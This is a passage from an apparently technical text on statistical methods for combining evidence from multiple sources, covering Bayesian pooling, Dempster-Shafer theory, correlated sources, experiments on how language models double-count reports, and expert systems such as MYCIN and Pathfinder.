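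Shared information therefore justifies geometric averaging. Dietrich and List defend the linear pool only as a fair procedure for representing a group's opinions. When readers have private information, the linear pool is too cautious, and *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* proves that a fixed weighted average of differing forecasts is underconfident. Most real groups of readers share some evidence and hold some privately, so neither averaging nor multiplying is right for them.

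*LLM-Prior* (Huang, 2025) uses the logarithmic pool to merge probability distributions from several language-model agents, each with its own context. Huang justifies the choice by external Bayesianity and calls the logarithmic pool the only rule with this property, but Dietrich and List describe others, whose weights vary with the opinions. The larger problem is that separate contexts may contain separate evidence, which the pool does not add up. Suppose that two agents with no initial view on a coin's bias see different sets of ten tosses, each with eight heads. The pool returns the distribution that either agent had after ten tosses, although together they have seen twenty.

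### Why a vote threshold drifts

Many systems count how many sources assert a hypothesis instead of computing probabilities. Wu proves that a rule of this kind is equivalent to a threshold on the posterior probability, but that the threshold changes with the number of sources.

Suppose that every reader asserts fraud with probability α when there is fraud and β when there is none, and that α is larger than β. An assertion adds A = ln(α/β) to the log-odds. Silence adds D = ln((1 − α)/(1 − β)), which is negative. If k of n conditionally independent readers assert fraud, then

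posterior log-odds = prior log-odds + kA + (n − k)D

which rearranges to

posterior log-odds = prior log-odds + nD + k(A − D)

For a fixed n, the posterior rises with k. Requiring at least t votes is therefore the same as requiring the posterior log-odds to reach

T(n) = prior log-odds + nD + t(A − D)

Each additional source lowers this threshold by the size of D. For Wu's reader from the previous section (α = 0.9, β = 0.2), A is +1.50 and D is −2.08. Wu sets the prior at 0.2. With two assertions, the posterior depends heavily on how many readers stayed silent:

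| Sources read | Probability with two assertions | Assertions needed for a probability above 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.84 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.39 | 3 |
| 4 | 0.07 | 3 |
| 6 | 0.001 | 4 |

A system that asserts fraud on two votes therefore accepts a probability of 0.39 when it has read three sources and 0.001 when it has read six. The threshold falls faster with better readers, because their silence is stronger evidence. With α = 0.95 and β = 0.05, each extra source lowers it by 2.94. Requiring a fixed share of the votes would reduce the problem, since the number of votes needed, shown in the right-hand column, grows roughly in proportion to the number of sources.

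Unequal weights can make matters worse. Wu shows that the weight for each type of reader must be proportional to its A − D, and that putting the weights in the right order is not enough. Suppose the bank consults four weak readers, each with rates of 0.55 and 0.35 and a weight of 0.3, and one strong reader, with rates of 0.95 and 0.05 and a weight of 1.0. If only the weak readers assert fraud, the score is 1.2, but the combined likelihood ratio is 0.32, which is evidence against fraud. If only the strong reader asserts it, the score is 1.0 and the ratio is 4.4. The vote ranks the two cases in the wrong order, so no threshold on the score can accept the second case and reject the first.

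Wu's result covers fraud systems that add points for each rule triggered, and diagnostic panels that count positive tests. It has little practical effect if the number of sources hardly varies. If silence carries no information, as may be true of documents that a search failed to retrieve, D is zero and the result does not apply, but badly chosen weights can still put cases in the wrong order.

The fix is to sum the log-likelihood ratios, including those for sources that report nothing, and apply a threshold to the posterior. Wu derived this rule but did not deploy it in the running system, which reads up to 25 sources per case. None of the experiments compares combination rules. Wu also proposes testing whether the system's assertions become less accurate as the number of sources grows, after allowing for how common each label is, but has not run that test.

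### Noisy-OR

Noisy-OR treats each asserting source as a separate cause that could be enough to make the hypothesis true. If source i succeeds with probability qᵢ, then

P(H) = 1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂) …

Noisy-OR makes sense for combining causes. If a leaked password and a stolen card could each lead to fraud, fraud is avoided only if both fail to cause it. The formula makes less sense for combining reports, because it has no term for false alarms or for evidence against the hypothesis. In the opening table, noisy-OR combines two reports of 0.1 into 0.19, although from an even prior each report is strong evidence against fraud.

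Wu points out that noisy-OR is not a special case of adding log-likelihood ratios. With every q equal to 0.5, one to four assertions give log-odds of 0, 1.10, 1.95 and 2.71. The increases shrink, whereas independent reports of equal strength would each add the same amount. Wu regards this as some protection against unreliable readers, since the number of assertions alone cannot produce certainty. The protection is limited because the increases level off at 0.69, and ten such assertions give a probability of 99.9%.

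### Dempster's rule and Zadeh's counterexample

Dempster-Shafer theory, which grew out of Arthur Dempster's work in the 1960s and Glenn Shafer's 1976 book, allows a source to leave some of its belief uncommitted. For example, a source might assign 0.9 to "fraud" and leave the other 0.1 uncommitted by assigning it to "fraud or genuine". These amounts are called masses. Dempster's rule multiplies each mass from one source by each mass from the other and assigns the product to the outcomes that the two answers share. It discards the products of answers that share no outcome and rescales the rest to sum to 1.

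The result depends on how the readers treat the remainder. If both assign 0.1 to fraud and 0.9 to "genuine", the combined belief in fraud is 0.012. If they leave the 0.9 uncommitted, it is 0.19, the same as under noisy-OR. Belief also differs from probability. In *Rejoinder to Comments on "Reasoning With Belief Functions"*, the computer scientist Judea Pearl interprets belief as a probability of provability, the chance that the evidence proves the hypothesis. A bank therefore cannot simply apply its 20% probability threshold to a belief value.

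In Lotfi Zadeh's counterexample to Dempster's rule, one doctor gives a patient a 0.99 probability of meningitis and 0.01 of a brain tumour, while another gives 0.99 to concussion and 0.01 to a brain tumour. The tumour is the only diagnosis both consider possible, so the rule discards 99.99% of the combined mass and assigns the tumour a probability of 1.

One reply is that the problem lies in the inputs, because each doctor has in effect declared the other's main diagnosis impossible. *Zadeh Example*, part of the documentation for a statistical software package, credits this argument to a 2005 paper by Rolf Haenni. The multiplicative pool gives the same absurd answer, because any probability multiplied by zero is zero. If each doctor instead gives the other's diagnosis 0.01 and their own 0.98, the rule gives the tumour a probability of 0.5%. *Zadeh Example* also reworks the case on the assumption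 that at least one doctor is right, without saying which. This assigns 0.98 to "meningitis or concussion", and the tumour's probability is then about 1%.

Xu, Yang and Wang (2025), in *Make evidence theory probabilistic again*, defend Dempster's rule because it reduces to Bayes' rule when no source leaves belief uncommitted. For this to hold, the prior must be entered only once, as the first piece of evidence, and each later source must supply likelihoods rescaled to sum to 1. For example, a likelihood ratio of 20 becomes masses of 20/21 and 1/21, and combining them with a 1% prior gives 16.8%, as Bayes' rule does. Dezert, Tchamova and Han, who remain critical, built an electronic circuit to combine two sources like Zadeh's doctors and say that its output invalidates Dempster's rule. But the output counts against the rule only if the circuit combines its signals in the way the doctors' opinions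 ought to be combined, which is the point in dispute.

If the doctors are fallible, the bank's designers would want the calculation to include that. Shafer's discounting method moves part of each source's mass to "don't know". Moving 10% in Zadeh's example gives meningitis and concussion 47% each and the tumour 1%, and leaves 5% uncommitted. The result depends on the percentage moved, which somebody has to choose.

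### What MAKER changes

*Maximum Likelihood Evidential Reasoning* (Yang and Xu, 2025) proposes MAKER, a framework that estimates the weight of each source and the reliability of each piece of evidence from data. A source's weight measures its ability to give correct judgments, and the reliability of a piece of evidence measures how far it represents the correct outcome. MAKER sets both to the values that maximise the probability the combined result gives to the true answer in past cases. It also calculates an index of dependence between pieces of evidence, and reduces to Dempster's rule or Bayes' rule under stated conditions.

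Yang and Xu illustrate MAKER with 6,300 simulated patients. Only 1,100 have results for both a saliva test and a blood test, and the disease status of 300 of the 6,300 is unknown. MAKER keeps the incomplete records, using all the patients with a given test to estimate what that test shows and those with both to estimate the dependence between the two tests.

Multiplying the likelihood ratios of two tests can overstate the evidence when the tests are dependent. Of the 1,000 patients with both results and a known diagnosis, 100 have the disease. A positive saliva test has a likelihood ratio of about 14 and a positive blood test about 22. Multiplying them gives 311, which implies a 97% probability of disease when both tests are positive. The actual figure is 82%, since 93 of the 113 patients with two positive tests have the disease. The joint likelihood ratio is only 42, because healthy patients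 with one false positive often have the other too.

### Learned weights

Logistic regression is a simpler and more common way to learn weights from past cases. It keeps the form of a sum:

log-odds = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

where each x is a reader's report and the coefficients b are the values that make the known outcomes most probable. If the reports are exact log-likelihood ratios from conditionally independent sources, b₀ is the prior log-odds and every other coefficient is 1, which is the sum in the bank's table. If they are not, the fitting adjusts the coefficients to compensate.

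IBM's Watson, which beat two champions of the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011, is the best-known historical case. For each clue, Watson generated many candidate answers. Separate programs scored each candidate on criteria such as whether it was the right type of thing, whether the dates fitted, and how well passages of text supported it. Logistic regression models, trained on past clues with known answers, combined the scores into an estimate of the chance that the candidate was correct. Watson used this estimate to rank the candidates and decide whether to buzz in. Its engineers could add a new scorer and refit the models instead of setting the scorer's weight by hand.

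The disadvantage for an audit is that each coefficient depends on the other sources in the model. Yang and Xu's 1,000 patients make this visible if x is 1 for a positive test and 0 for a negative one:

| | Each test fitted alone | Both tests fitted together |
|---|---|---|
| Saliva coefficient | 5.58 | 3.26 |
| Blood coefficient | 6.54 | 4.73 |
| Probability of disease if both are positive | 97%, adding the separate weights | 83% |

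Fitting the tests together lowers both coefficients, which brings the prediction close to the observed 82%. The saliva test is as informative as before, but its coefficient of 3.26 measures only what it adds once the blood result is known. If one report were an exact copy of another, the data would determine only the sum of their coefficients. Weights of 1 and 0 would predict as well as two weights of 0.5, so a source with a weight of 0 may still be informative. A source that is evidence of fraud when used alone can receive a negative coefficient if it mainly helps by cancelling another source's errors.

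The fitted coefficients also give wrong probabilities when a source is missing. Of the patients with a positive saliva test, 61% have the disease. If the blood result is unavailable and the system leaves out its term, the joint model gives a probability of 4%, because leaving out the term is the same as entering a negative result. The system needs a separate model for patients with only a saliva test, in which a positive result will have a different coefficient.

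## Sources that share an origin

Suppose the bank also buys a risk score from an outside supplier, and the supplier uses the same transaction model. The bank now has two reports, each with a likelihood ratio of 20. If it enters both, the probability of fraud rises from 23% to 86%, although nobody has learned anything new about the payment. This double counting can reverse a decision. Without the customer's message, the correct probability is 9.2% and the bank lets the payment through, but entering both reports raises the probability to 67% and the bank holds the payment.

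Each row of the bank's table would still be correct on its own, so a reviewer could find the error only by asking where the two scores came from. Exact copies are easier to handle, but sources more often share only part of their origin, as when two investigators read the same file or two classifiers learn from overlapping data. The second source then adds some evidence, but less than an independent one would.

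### The effective number of sources

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. Suppose that k sources estimate the same quantity, that their errors follow normal distributions with the same variance v, and that any two errors have a correlation of r. The average of the k estimates then has the variance

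v × [1 + (k − 1)r] / k

The average of n independent estimates has the variance v/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of sources:

n = k / [1 + (k − 1)r]

When the correlation between sources is 0.5, four sources are worth 1.6 independent ones and ten are worth 1.8. Adding more sources never raises this above 2, because the equivalent number of independent sources approaches 1 divided by the correlation as the number of sources grows.

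The formula carries over to weights of evidence if the scores follow normal distributions with the same spread among fraudulent and genuine payments. The bank adds the k weights and divides the sum by 1 + (k − 1)r, where r is the correlation among payments with the same true answer. For the two risk scores, this gives:

| Correlation between the two scores | Worth in independent scores | Added to log-odds | Probability of fraud |
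|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | +5.99 | 86% |
| 0.3 | 1.54 | +4.61 | 60% |
| 0.6 | 1.25 | +3.74 | 39% |
| 1 | 1 | +3.00 | 23% |

Other kinds of report need other formulas. *Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments* (Jacobs, 1995) found that the equivalent number of independent experts sometimes has an exact value and sometimes only upper and lower bounds.

*Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) derives the same formula for several readers of one document. The document differs from the truth by an error with variance s², and each reader adds a separate error with variance t², so r = s²/(s² + t²). Extra readers average out the reading errors but do not reduce the document's error. If the readers tend to misread the document in the same way, extra readers help even less.

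Bara tested this with a small language model that read memos about fictional companies and worked out each company's revenue. When the calculation treated all reports as independent, its 95% intervals contained the true revenue 94% of the time with one report per company, but only 26% with 32 reports on the same memo. With 16 reports on 16 memos, each with its own error, the figure was 93%. The model's reading errors on the same memo had a correlation of 0.72. Given this correlation and Bara's estimates of the two variances, 32 reports on one memo are worth about 1.2 independent reports.

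### What the reports alone cannot reveal

Suppose two reports both indicate fraud, each is right 70% of the time, and the prior probability of fraud is 50%. If one report is a copy of the other, the probability of fraud is 70%. If they are independent, it is 84.5%. The reports look the same in both cases, so Bara concludes that a rule that uses only the reports and their accuracy cannot be right in both. Any single answer will be wrong by at least 7 percentage points in one of them.

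Similar wording is weak evidence that sources share an origin. Bara grouped reports by how similar their stated reasoning was. Changing how the documents presented their information changed the average number of groups by 1.4, while a fourfold change in the number of independent documents changed it by 0.04.

The remedy therefore depends on what else the bank knows. If it has enough past cases that contain both reports, it can estimate the weight of one given the other, as Yang and Xu did with their two medical tests. If it knows where the reports came from but has little data on how they vary together, it can group them and apply a discount. If it has no record of their origins, it can look for signs of copying or choose a rule that is safe whatever the correlation between them.

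### Grouping by provenance

Wu proposes putting sources into blocks if they have the same author, descend from the same document, or come from readers who saw summaries of one another's sources. The bank adds the weights within each block and multiplies the sum by

1 / [1 + ρ(m − 1)]

where m is the number of sources in the block and ρ is their average correlation once the true answer is known. It then adds up the blocks. Sources in different blocks keep their full weight, which they would lose under a single discount applied to everything. The discount works in both directions, so a block of mostly silent sources also lowers the probability by less.

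This is the same effective-number formula, so it is exact for normal errors with equal variances. Wu presents it as an approximation for other cases and proposes estimating ρ from past outcomes, but has not done this or tested the grouping.

Grouping errors can have a large effect when a language model combines the sources. Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, gave four small open models 160 words of evidence for one side of a disputed question. They kept the words and their order fixed and changed only the number of records. Splitting text from one source into four records raised the probability of that side's answer by 10 to 33 percentage points. Merging text from four sources into one record lowered it by 9 to 32 points.

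Some of this effect came from the extra headers and labels. When Liu and colleagues gave both versions the same number of slots and the same length, the effect shrank to between 0.6 and 13 points, though it kept the same direction in all 16 comparisons. It was less consistent in another test with advertising for invented products, where splitting one campaign's text into four records raised its influence on three models and lowered it on the fourth. Even so, developers may unintentionally change the weight of the evidence when they decide how to split documents into records.

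### Detecting copying from shared errors

If nobody recorded where a database's entries came from, their errors can provide a clue. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues, 2009) gives an example with five researchers and their employers. A majority vote among three independent sources finds the right employer for four researchers and ties on the fifth. When two more sources copy the least accurate of the three, one with a small change, the vote gives the wrong employer for three of the five.

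Shared mistakes are much stronger evidence of copying than shared correct entries, because accurate sources agree on correct entries anyway. Suppose two databases are each right about 80% of entries, and a wrong entry is equally likely to take any of ten values. Independent databases would share a wrong value in 0.2 × 0.2/10 = 0.4% of entries. If one database copied everything from the other, they would share a wrong value in 20% of entries. Each shared error therefore has a likelihood ratio of 50 in favour of copying, while each shared correct entry has a ratio of only 0.8/0.64 = 1.25. With yes-or-no entries, there is only one possible wrong value, so the ratio for a shared error falls to 5.

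Berti-Equille and colleagues suggest identifying the copier by comparing each source's accuracy on the entries it shares with the other source to its accuracy on its remaining entries. A source whose accuracy differs between the two sets is more likely to have copied.

The method has several weaknesses. A source may copy only some topics, or copy late and so appear to disagree with an original that has since changed. People with similar tastes may give films similar ratings without copying, and ratings have no true value that would reveal an error. The bank also has to know which shared entries are wrong, and it cannot infer this from agreement alone, as the earlier example of the outdated register showed.

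### Covariance intersection

Engineers face the same problem when several sensors track one object. If the sensors share estimates over a network, a sensor can receive its own information back as part of another sensor's estimate. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) lists such networks and the reuse of old map data among the cases where the correlations between estimates are often unknown. Covariance intersection, which Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann published in 1997, combines two estimates without needing the correlation between them.

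For estimates x₁ and x₂ with variances P₁ and P₂, it works as follows:

1. Take the precision of each estimate, which is 1 divided by its variance.
2. Choose a number w between 0 and 1, and multiply the precisions by w and 1 − w.
3. Add the results to get the combined precision: 1/P = w/P₁ + (1 − w)/P₂.
4. Average the estimates in proportion to their weighted precisions: x = P × [w x₁/P₁ + (1 − w) x₂/P₂].

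The formula for independent estimates is the covariance intersection formula without the weights w and 1 − w. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) applies both formulas to two estimates, each with a variance of 1. The independent formula gives a combined variance of 0.5, while covariance intersection gives 1 for any w.

Designers usually choose w to make the combined uncertainty as small as possible. For a single number, this means keeping the more precise estimate and discarding the other. The method is more useful when the estimates are more precise in different respects. Suppose one position reading has a variance of 1 from east to west and 4 from north to south, and another has the reverse. With w = 0.5, the combined variance is 1.6 in each direction, for a total of 3.2, compared with 5 for either reading alone. If the readings were independent, the combined variance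 could be 0.8 in each direction.

In return, the stated uncertainty is never too small, whatever the correlation and whatever w the designer chooses. According to *Collaborative Bearing Estimation Using Set Membership Methods* (2023), this guarantee requires that neither input understate its own uncertainty. The method therefore cannot repair an overconfident reader. *State Estimation* (2026) explains that it also cannot benefit from any independent information in the estimates.

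For normal distributions, covariance intersection is the logarithmic pool from the previous section. If a bank pooled the evidence from its two risk scores this way, it would average the two weights of 3.00 and get 3.00. The probability of fraud would then be 23%, which is correct if the scores are copies and far too low if they are independent.

### The cautious rule

Thierry Denœux's cautious rule, published in 2008, serves the same purpose in Dempster-Shafer theory. When each source supports a single answer, it has three steps:

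1. For each source, note which answer it supports and how much mass it leaves uncommitted.
2. Where several sources support the same answer, keep only the strongest, which leaves the least mass uncommitted.
3. Combine what remains by Dempster's rule.

If one source assigns 0.9 to fraud and another assigns 0.6, they leave 0.1 and 0.4 uncommitted. Dempster's rule multiplies the uncommitted amounts to get 0.04, so the combined belief in fraud is 0.96. The cautious rule keeps only the smaller amount, 0.1, so the belief stays at 0.9, even if either source is entered again.

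If the weaker source instead assigns its 0.6 to "genuine", the cautious rule counts both sources and gives the same result as Dempster's rule, a belief in fraud of 0.78. The cautious rule therefore preserves conflict between sources but ignores corroboration, so ten independent witnesses to the same fact count no more than the most convincing one. The rule also requires every source to leave some mass uncommitted, so it cannot process a source that reports ordinary probabilities, which commit all of it.

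### Telling language models to count each source once

Developers often handle shared origins by instructing a language model to count each source once. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) tested whether this helps, using artificial cases simple enough to have an exact answer.

Each case has a hidden state of 0 or 1, with a prior probability of 25%, 50% or 75% for state 1. Each of two sources forms its own reading of the state and issues three reports. Each report gives its source's reading, flipped with a fixed probability. The researchers chose the probabilities of a wrong reading and of a flip so that any single report was right 65% of the time, and the correlation between the correctness of two reports from one source was 0, 0.3, 0.6 or 1. At a correlation of 0, the readings are always right and all errors come from independent flips, while at 1,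 all errors come from the readings and a source's three reports are identical.

Each level had 744 cases, for a total of 2,976. The prompt included the prior, the error rates, the correlation and the source of each report, which was enough for a model to calculate the exact posterior. The instruction was to use only the earliest report from each source and treat it as right 65% of the time.

The rule has a cost of its own, which Shao and colleagues calculated without running any model. Suppose the prior is even and all six reports favour state 1. If the reports are independent, the exact probability is 97.6%, but the rule uses only two of them and gives 77.5%. If each source's reports are identical, 77.5% is correct. Averaged over all cases, the squared distance from the exact posterior is:

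| Rule | Correlation 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count all six reports as independent | 0 | 0.009 | 0.021 | 0.030 |
| Count each source's earliest report | 0.045 | 0.024 | 0.012 | 0 |
| Count the majority of each source's reports once | 0.019 | 0.005 | 0.001 | 0 |

Taking the majority also counts each source once, but loses less than half as much as keeping one report out of three and discarding the other two unseen. The effective-number formula would be close but not exact here, because it assumes normally distributed errors. For three agreeing reports with a correlation of 0.3, it gives a value of 1.875 independent reports, while the actual value is 1.70.

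The researchers gave every case to four models with and without the instruction. At a correlation of 0, the results were:

| Model | Answers that matched the rule, of 744 | Squared distance without the instruction | With the instruction | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 744 | 0.000 | 0.044 | −0.044 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 744 | 0.000 | 0.044 | −0.044 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 727 | 0.014 | 0.043 | −0.030 |
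| GPT-6 Luna | 165 | 0.079 | 0.065 | +0.014 |

A squared distance of 0.044 corresponds to a typical error of about 21 percentage points. It also raises the expected Brier score by 0.044, which is a third of the 0.133 that even the exact posterior would score on these cases.

### Why obeying the rule differs from gaining by it

Opus and Sol had already found the exact posterior in almost every case, so when they followed the instruction perfectly, they replaced correct answers with the rule's answers and took on all of the rule's error. The rule could help Luna much more, because Luna's unaided answers stayed too close to the prior and were further from the exact posterior than the rule's answers were.

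Shao and colleagues break down the error of an instructed model into three parts:

error = the rule's own error + squared deviation from the rule + cross term

The cross term is negative if the model's deviations from the rule tend to point towards the exact answer. For Luna, the sum is 0.044 + 0.034 − 0.013 = 0.065. Luna seldom followed the rule, and 164 of its 165 matches came in cases where the rule's answer was the prior. But its deviations partly offset the rule's errors, and the total was lower than its unaided error of 0.079.

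The same instruction can help or hurt a model, depending on how correlated the reports are. Haiku overcounted agreeing reports at every correlation level, and when each source's three reports were identical, it treated them as worth about 2.9 independent reports. The instruction increased Haiku's error by 0.030 at a correlation of 0 and by 0.007 at 0.3, but reduced it by 0.010 at 0.6 and by 0.030 at 1. Haiku followed the instruction about equally often at correlations of 0 and 1, so a compliance check would not have detected the reversal.

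A gentler note did less harm. It said that different reports from one source can each add information, depending on how they arose, and warned against giving them too much or too little weight. This note never raised the error by more than 0.0002 in any of the 16 combinations of model and correlation level. Listing the reports under source headings, with no instruction, reduced the average error by less than 0.002 at every correlation level.

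The near-perfect unaided answers depended on the prompt's full description of how the reports arose. In a follow-up on 998 cases, Shao and colleagues withheld the error rates and described the correlation only in words. Opus then matched the exact posterior in 319 cases and Sol in 435, whereas both had matched it in all 998 with the full description. A bank will seldom know the error rates or the correlation, but it can still test an instruction by running its model with and without that instruction on cases with known outcomes and comparing the Brier scores.

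### Training models to follow provenance

A developer can also train the model to use provenance. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this with two small open models in *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*. Their prompts showed how often each source had been right before and which reports only repeated earlier ones. The training penalised a model if its answer changed when a report was repeated. It also required the model to adjust its answer after a new observation by the amount Bayes' rule prescribes, however many repetitions came before it.

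For comparison, the researchers trained the same models only to match the correct probabilities for single prompts. After eight repetitions of existing evidence, these models' log-odds had moved by about 1.0 to 1.1 on average, enough to turn a probability of 50% into roughly 74%. With the new training, the log-odds moved by about 0.1. The newly trained models' error in responding to new evidence also fell, by 41% to 44%, so they had not simply learned to ignore later reports. Huang and colleagues supplied the links between reports and assumed these links were correct, so the training does not help if the provenance record is missing or false.

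### Correlated errors between models

A complete provenance record can still miss dependence introduced by the models that read the sources. Bara's correlation of 0.72 came from repeated readings by one model, and using models from different companies may not remove the problem. Shao and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues, *Correlated errors in large language models*, which found that larger and more accurate models make highly correlated errors even when their designs and providers differ.

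The bank can measure this on payments with known outcomes, separately for fraudulent and genuine ones. Suppose two models each misjudge 10% of the genuine payments. If their errors were independent, both models would be wrong on 1% of these payments. If both are wrong on 5%, their errors have a correlation of (0.05 − 0.01)/(0.1 × 0.9) = 0.44. By the effective-number formula, which is only approximate for yes-or-no answers, five models with this correlation are equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones, even if each reads a different document.

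## Bayesian networks and other models of how sources interact

A discount for shared origin adjusts how much evidence a group of sources provides, but it cannot handle an interaction, where one report changes what another means. For example, the customer's message about a stolen phone reverses the meaning of the device record. A Bayesian network can represent such interactions because its graph shows which variables depend on which.

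### Nodes, edges and tables

Each node in the graph represents a variable, such as whether a pipe is leaking. An edge, drawn as an arrow from a parent node to a child node, means that the child's probabilities may depend on the parent's value. The arrows must not form a loop. Every node has a conditional probability table, which gives the probability of each value for every combination of its parents' values. A node without parents needs only a prior. The arrows and numbers can come from experts, from data or, more recently, from a language model.

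Multiplying the tables gives the joint distribution. Neil, Fenton and colleagues (2019), in *Modelling competing legal arguments using Bayesian model comparison and averaging*, give an example with four variables, in which A and C are the parents of B, and C is the parent of D:

P(A, B, C, D) = P(A) × P(C) × P(B | A, C) × P(D | C)

If all four variables are yes-or-no, the tables need 1 + 1 + 4 + 2 = 8 numbers, while an unrestricted distribution needs 15. The network needs fewer because it omits some arrows, and each missing arrow is a claim of independence that a reviewer can dispute.

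Inference means calculating the probability of something unobserved from what is known. The simplest method is to list every possible combination of values, discard those that conflict with the evidence, and add up the probabilities of the rest. The list doubles in length with each added yes-or-no variable, so software uses faster algorithms that exploit the missing arrows and still give the exact answer.

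*Combining evidence in risk analysis using Bayesian Networks* (Fenton and Neil, 2004) applies a Bayesian network to the purchase of a safety-critical component. The inputs include judgments of the supplier's quality and the component's complexity, and the number of faults found in testing. The buyer wants a 95% probability that the component will cause no failures in ten years. Across all components, this probability is 48%. For a component of medium complexity from a very good supplier, under heavy use, it rises to 70%. If testers of the highest quality then find no faults, it rises above 95% and the buyer can accept the component. If the buyer learns that the testing was very poor, the probability falls back to about 70%. A model that gave "no faults found" a fixed weight could not produce this drop, because the number of faults found is still zero.

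### Explaining away

Suppose that a leak is present in 1% of inspections and a sensor fault in 10%, independently of each other. The alarm sounds if either is present and never otherwise. In 10,000 inspections, this gives:

| Leak | Sensor fault | Inspections | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 10 | Yes |
| Yes | No | 90 | Yes |
| No | Yes | 990 | Yes |
| No | No | 8,910 | No |

The alarm sounds in 1,090 inspections, and 100 of these have a leak, so the alarm raises the probability of a leak from 1% to 9.2%. If a technician then confirms a sensor fault, only the 1,000 inspections with a fault remain, and 10 of them have a leak. The probability falls back to 1% because the fault is enough to account for the alarm. This pattern is called explaining away.

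On its own, the fault report is irrelevant to leaks, which are present in 1% of inspections with or without a fault. A table of separately measured weights would therefore give the alarm +2.30 and the fault report 0, and put the probability of a leak at 9.2%. Once the alarm has sounded, the fault report's correct weight is −2.30, because a fault is present in only 10% of alarms with a leak but in all alarms without one. If the fault report comes first, both weights are 0, so the order changes how much is credited to each source but not the total.

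The effect is partial if a fault does not always set off the alarm. If a fault sets it off only half the time when there is no leak, the alarm raises the probability of a leak to 16.8%, and the fault report then lowers it to 2%.

A reviewer can see from the arrows where this can happen. *An Incremental Explanation of Inference in Bayesian Networks for Increasing Model Trustworthiness* (Kyrimi, Mossadegh and colleagues, 2020) sets out the rules for three connected variables. In a chain (A → B → C) or a fork (A ← B → C), A and C become independent once B is known. The bank's sum of weights relies on forks, with fraud as B and the reports as its children. When two arrows meet (A → B ← C), A and C are independent until someone observes B, or something that B affects, and then they become dependent. A leak and a sensor fault are A and C in this pattern, and the alarm is B.

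### MYCIN and PROSPECTOR

The first medical expert systems, in the 1960s and early 1970s, used naive Bayes. Several of them made more accurate diagnoses than experienced doctors (Heckerman, Horvitz and Nathwani, 1992, *Toward Normative Expert Systems*). But they covered small areas of medicine, and one research group found that accuracy fell as the number of symptoms and signs grew, because the independence assumption of naive Bayes failed. Many researchers concluded that probability was impractical for larger problems and looked for alternatives.

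The best-known alternative was the certainty factor, which Edward Shortliffe and Bruce Buchanan devised for MYCIN, a program for diagnosing and treating blood infections and meningitis. Experts gave each if-then rule a number between −1 and 1 for how much the "if" part should raise or lower belief in the "then" part. Two positive factors x and y for the same conclusion combine to x + y − xy, so two rules with factors of 0.7 give 0.91.

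Heckerman later showed that this formula is Bayesian updating on another scale. A likelihood ratio of at least 1 corresponds to a certainty factor of 1 − 1/ratio, and a ratio below 1 corresponds to a factor of the ratio minus 1. Two factors of 0.7, for example, are each equivalent to a ratio of 3.33. These ratios multiply to 11.1, which converts back to a factor of 0.91. MYCIN's rule therefore depends on conditional independence just as naive Bayes does, although this is hard to see from the notation. With more than two possible diseases, the rule also assumes that findings are independent among all patients who lack a given disease, even though those patients have a mixture of other diseases that would make their findings correlated.

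Heckerman and colleagues also object that a certainty factor applies regardless of why the rule's "if" part is believed. In their example, a rule states that peritonitis, an inflammation of the lining of the abdomen, is evidence of appendicitis. A patient's vaginal bleeding suggests a ruptured ectopic pregnancy, which can also cause peritonitis. The bleeding makes peritonitis more likely, so the rule raises the probability of appendicitis. That probability should fall, because the pregnancy would explain the peritonitis. The same mistake would occur with the alarm if one rule led from sensor faults to alarms and another from alarms to leaks, because a report of a fault would then increase belief in a leak.

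PROSPECTOR, an expert system for mineral exploration developed at SRI International in the 1970s, used likelihood ratios explicitly. Each rule had one ratio for when the evidence was present and another for when it was absent, so the system could count missing evidence against a deposit. In this scheme, Wu's example reader would have a ratio of 4.5 for an assertion and 0.125 for silence.

PROSPECTOR's geologists also had to supply prior probabilities for both the evidence and the hypothesis, and these two priors and the two ratios can be inconsistent. With a prior of 20% for the hypothesis, Wu's two ratios imply that the reader makes an assertion in 34% of cases. If the expert has estimated 50% instead, no probability distribution fits all four numbers. PROSPECTOR worked around such conflicts by interpolation. A Bayesian network avoids them, because any set of valid conditional probability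 tables defines a consistent distribution.

### Pathfinder's two versions

The Pathfinder project, which began in 1983, compared the alternatives in an expert system for diagnosing lymph node diseases from what a pathologist sees under a microscope. Its developers first tried if-then rules and then a version of Dempster-Shafer theory, which satisfied their expert, Bharat Nathwani. According to Heckerman and colleagues, the developers then switched the program to naive Bayes without telling Nathwani, who exclaimed after several cases that its accuracy had improved significantly. A later formal study, which defined accuracy as agreement with the expert, found naive Bayes more accurate than both Dempster-Shafer theory and certainty factors.

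The developers knew that the independence assumption was false. In some diseases, for example, abundant follicles make damage to the neighbouring sinuses much more likely. They therefore built a Bayesian network with over 60 diseases and over 100 microscopic features. To make the task manageable, they drew many small networks, each for telling similar diseases apart, and merged them. Heckerman describes this method in *Probabilistic Similarity Networks* (2019, first published in 1991).

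*An Evaluation of the Diagnostic Accuracy of Pathfinder* (Heckerman and Nathwani, 1991) compared the network with the earlier independence model on 53 cases that other pathologists had referred to Nathwani. A non-specialist pathologist entered the features she saw into both versions. Nathwani then rated how well each version's probabilities matched his own beliefs, without knowing which version had produced them.

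The researchers also calculated how much each version's errors would harm a patient. Nathwani rated the harm of having one disease and being diagnosed with another in micromorts (one micromort is a one-in-a-million chance of death). The loss in each case was the expected harm from acting on Pathfinder's probabilities instead of Nathwani's.

| | Independence model | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities in the model | 16,620 | 74,854 |
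| Probabilities the expert supplied | 16,620 | 13,736 |
| Approximate construction time | 48 hours | 85 hours |
| Mean rating out of 10 | 7.99 | 8.94 |
| Cases with the same best diagnosis as the expert | 47 of 53 | 50 of 53 |
| Mean loss per case | 340 micromorts | 16 micromorts |

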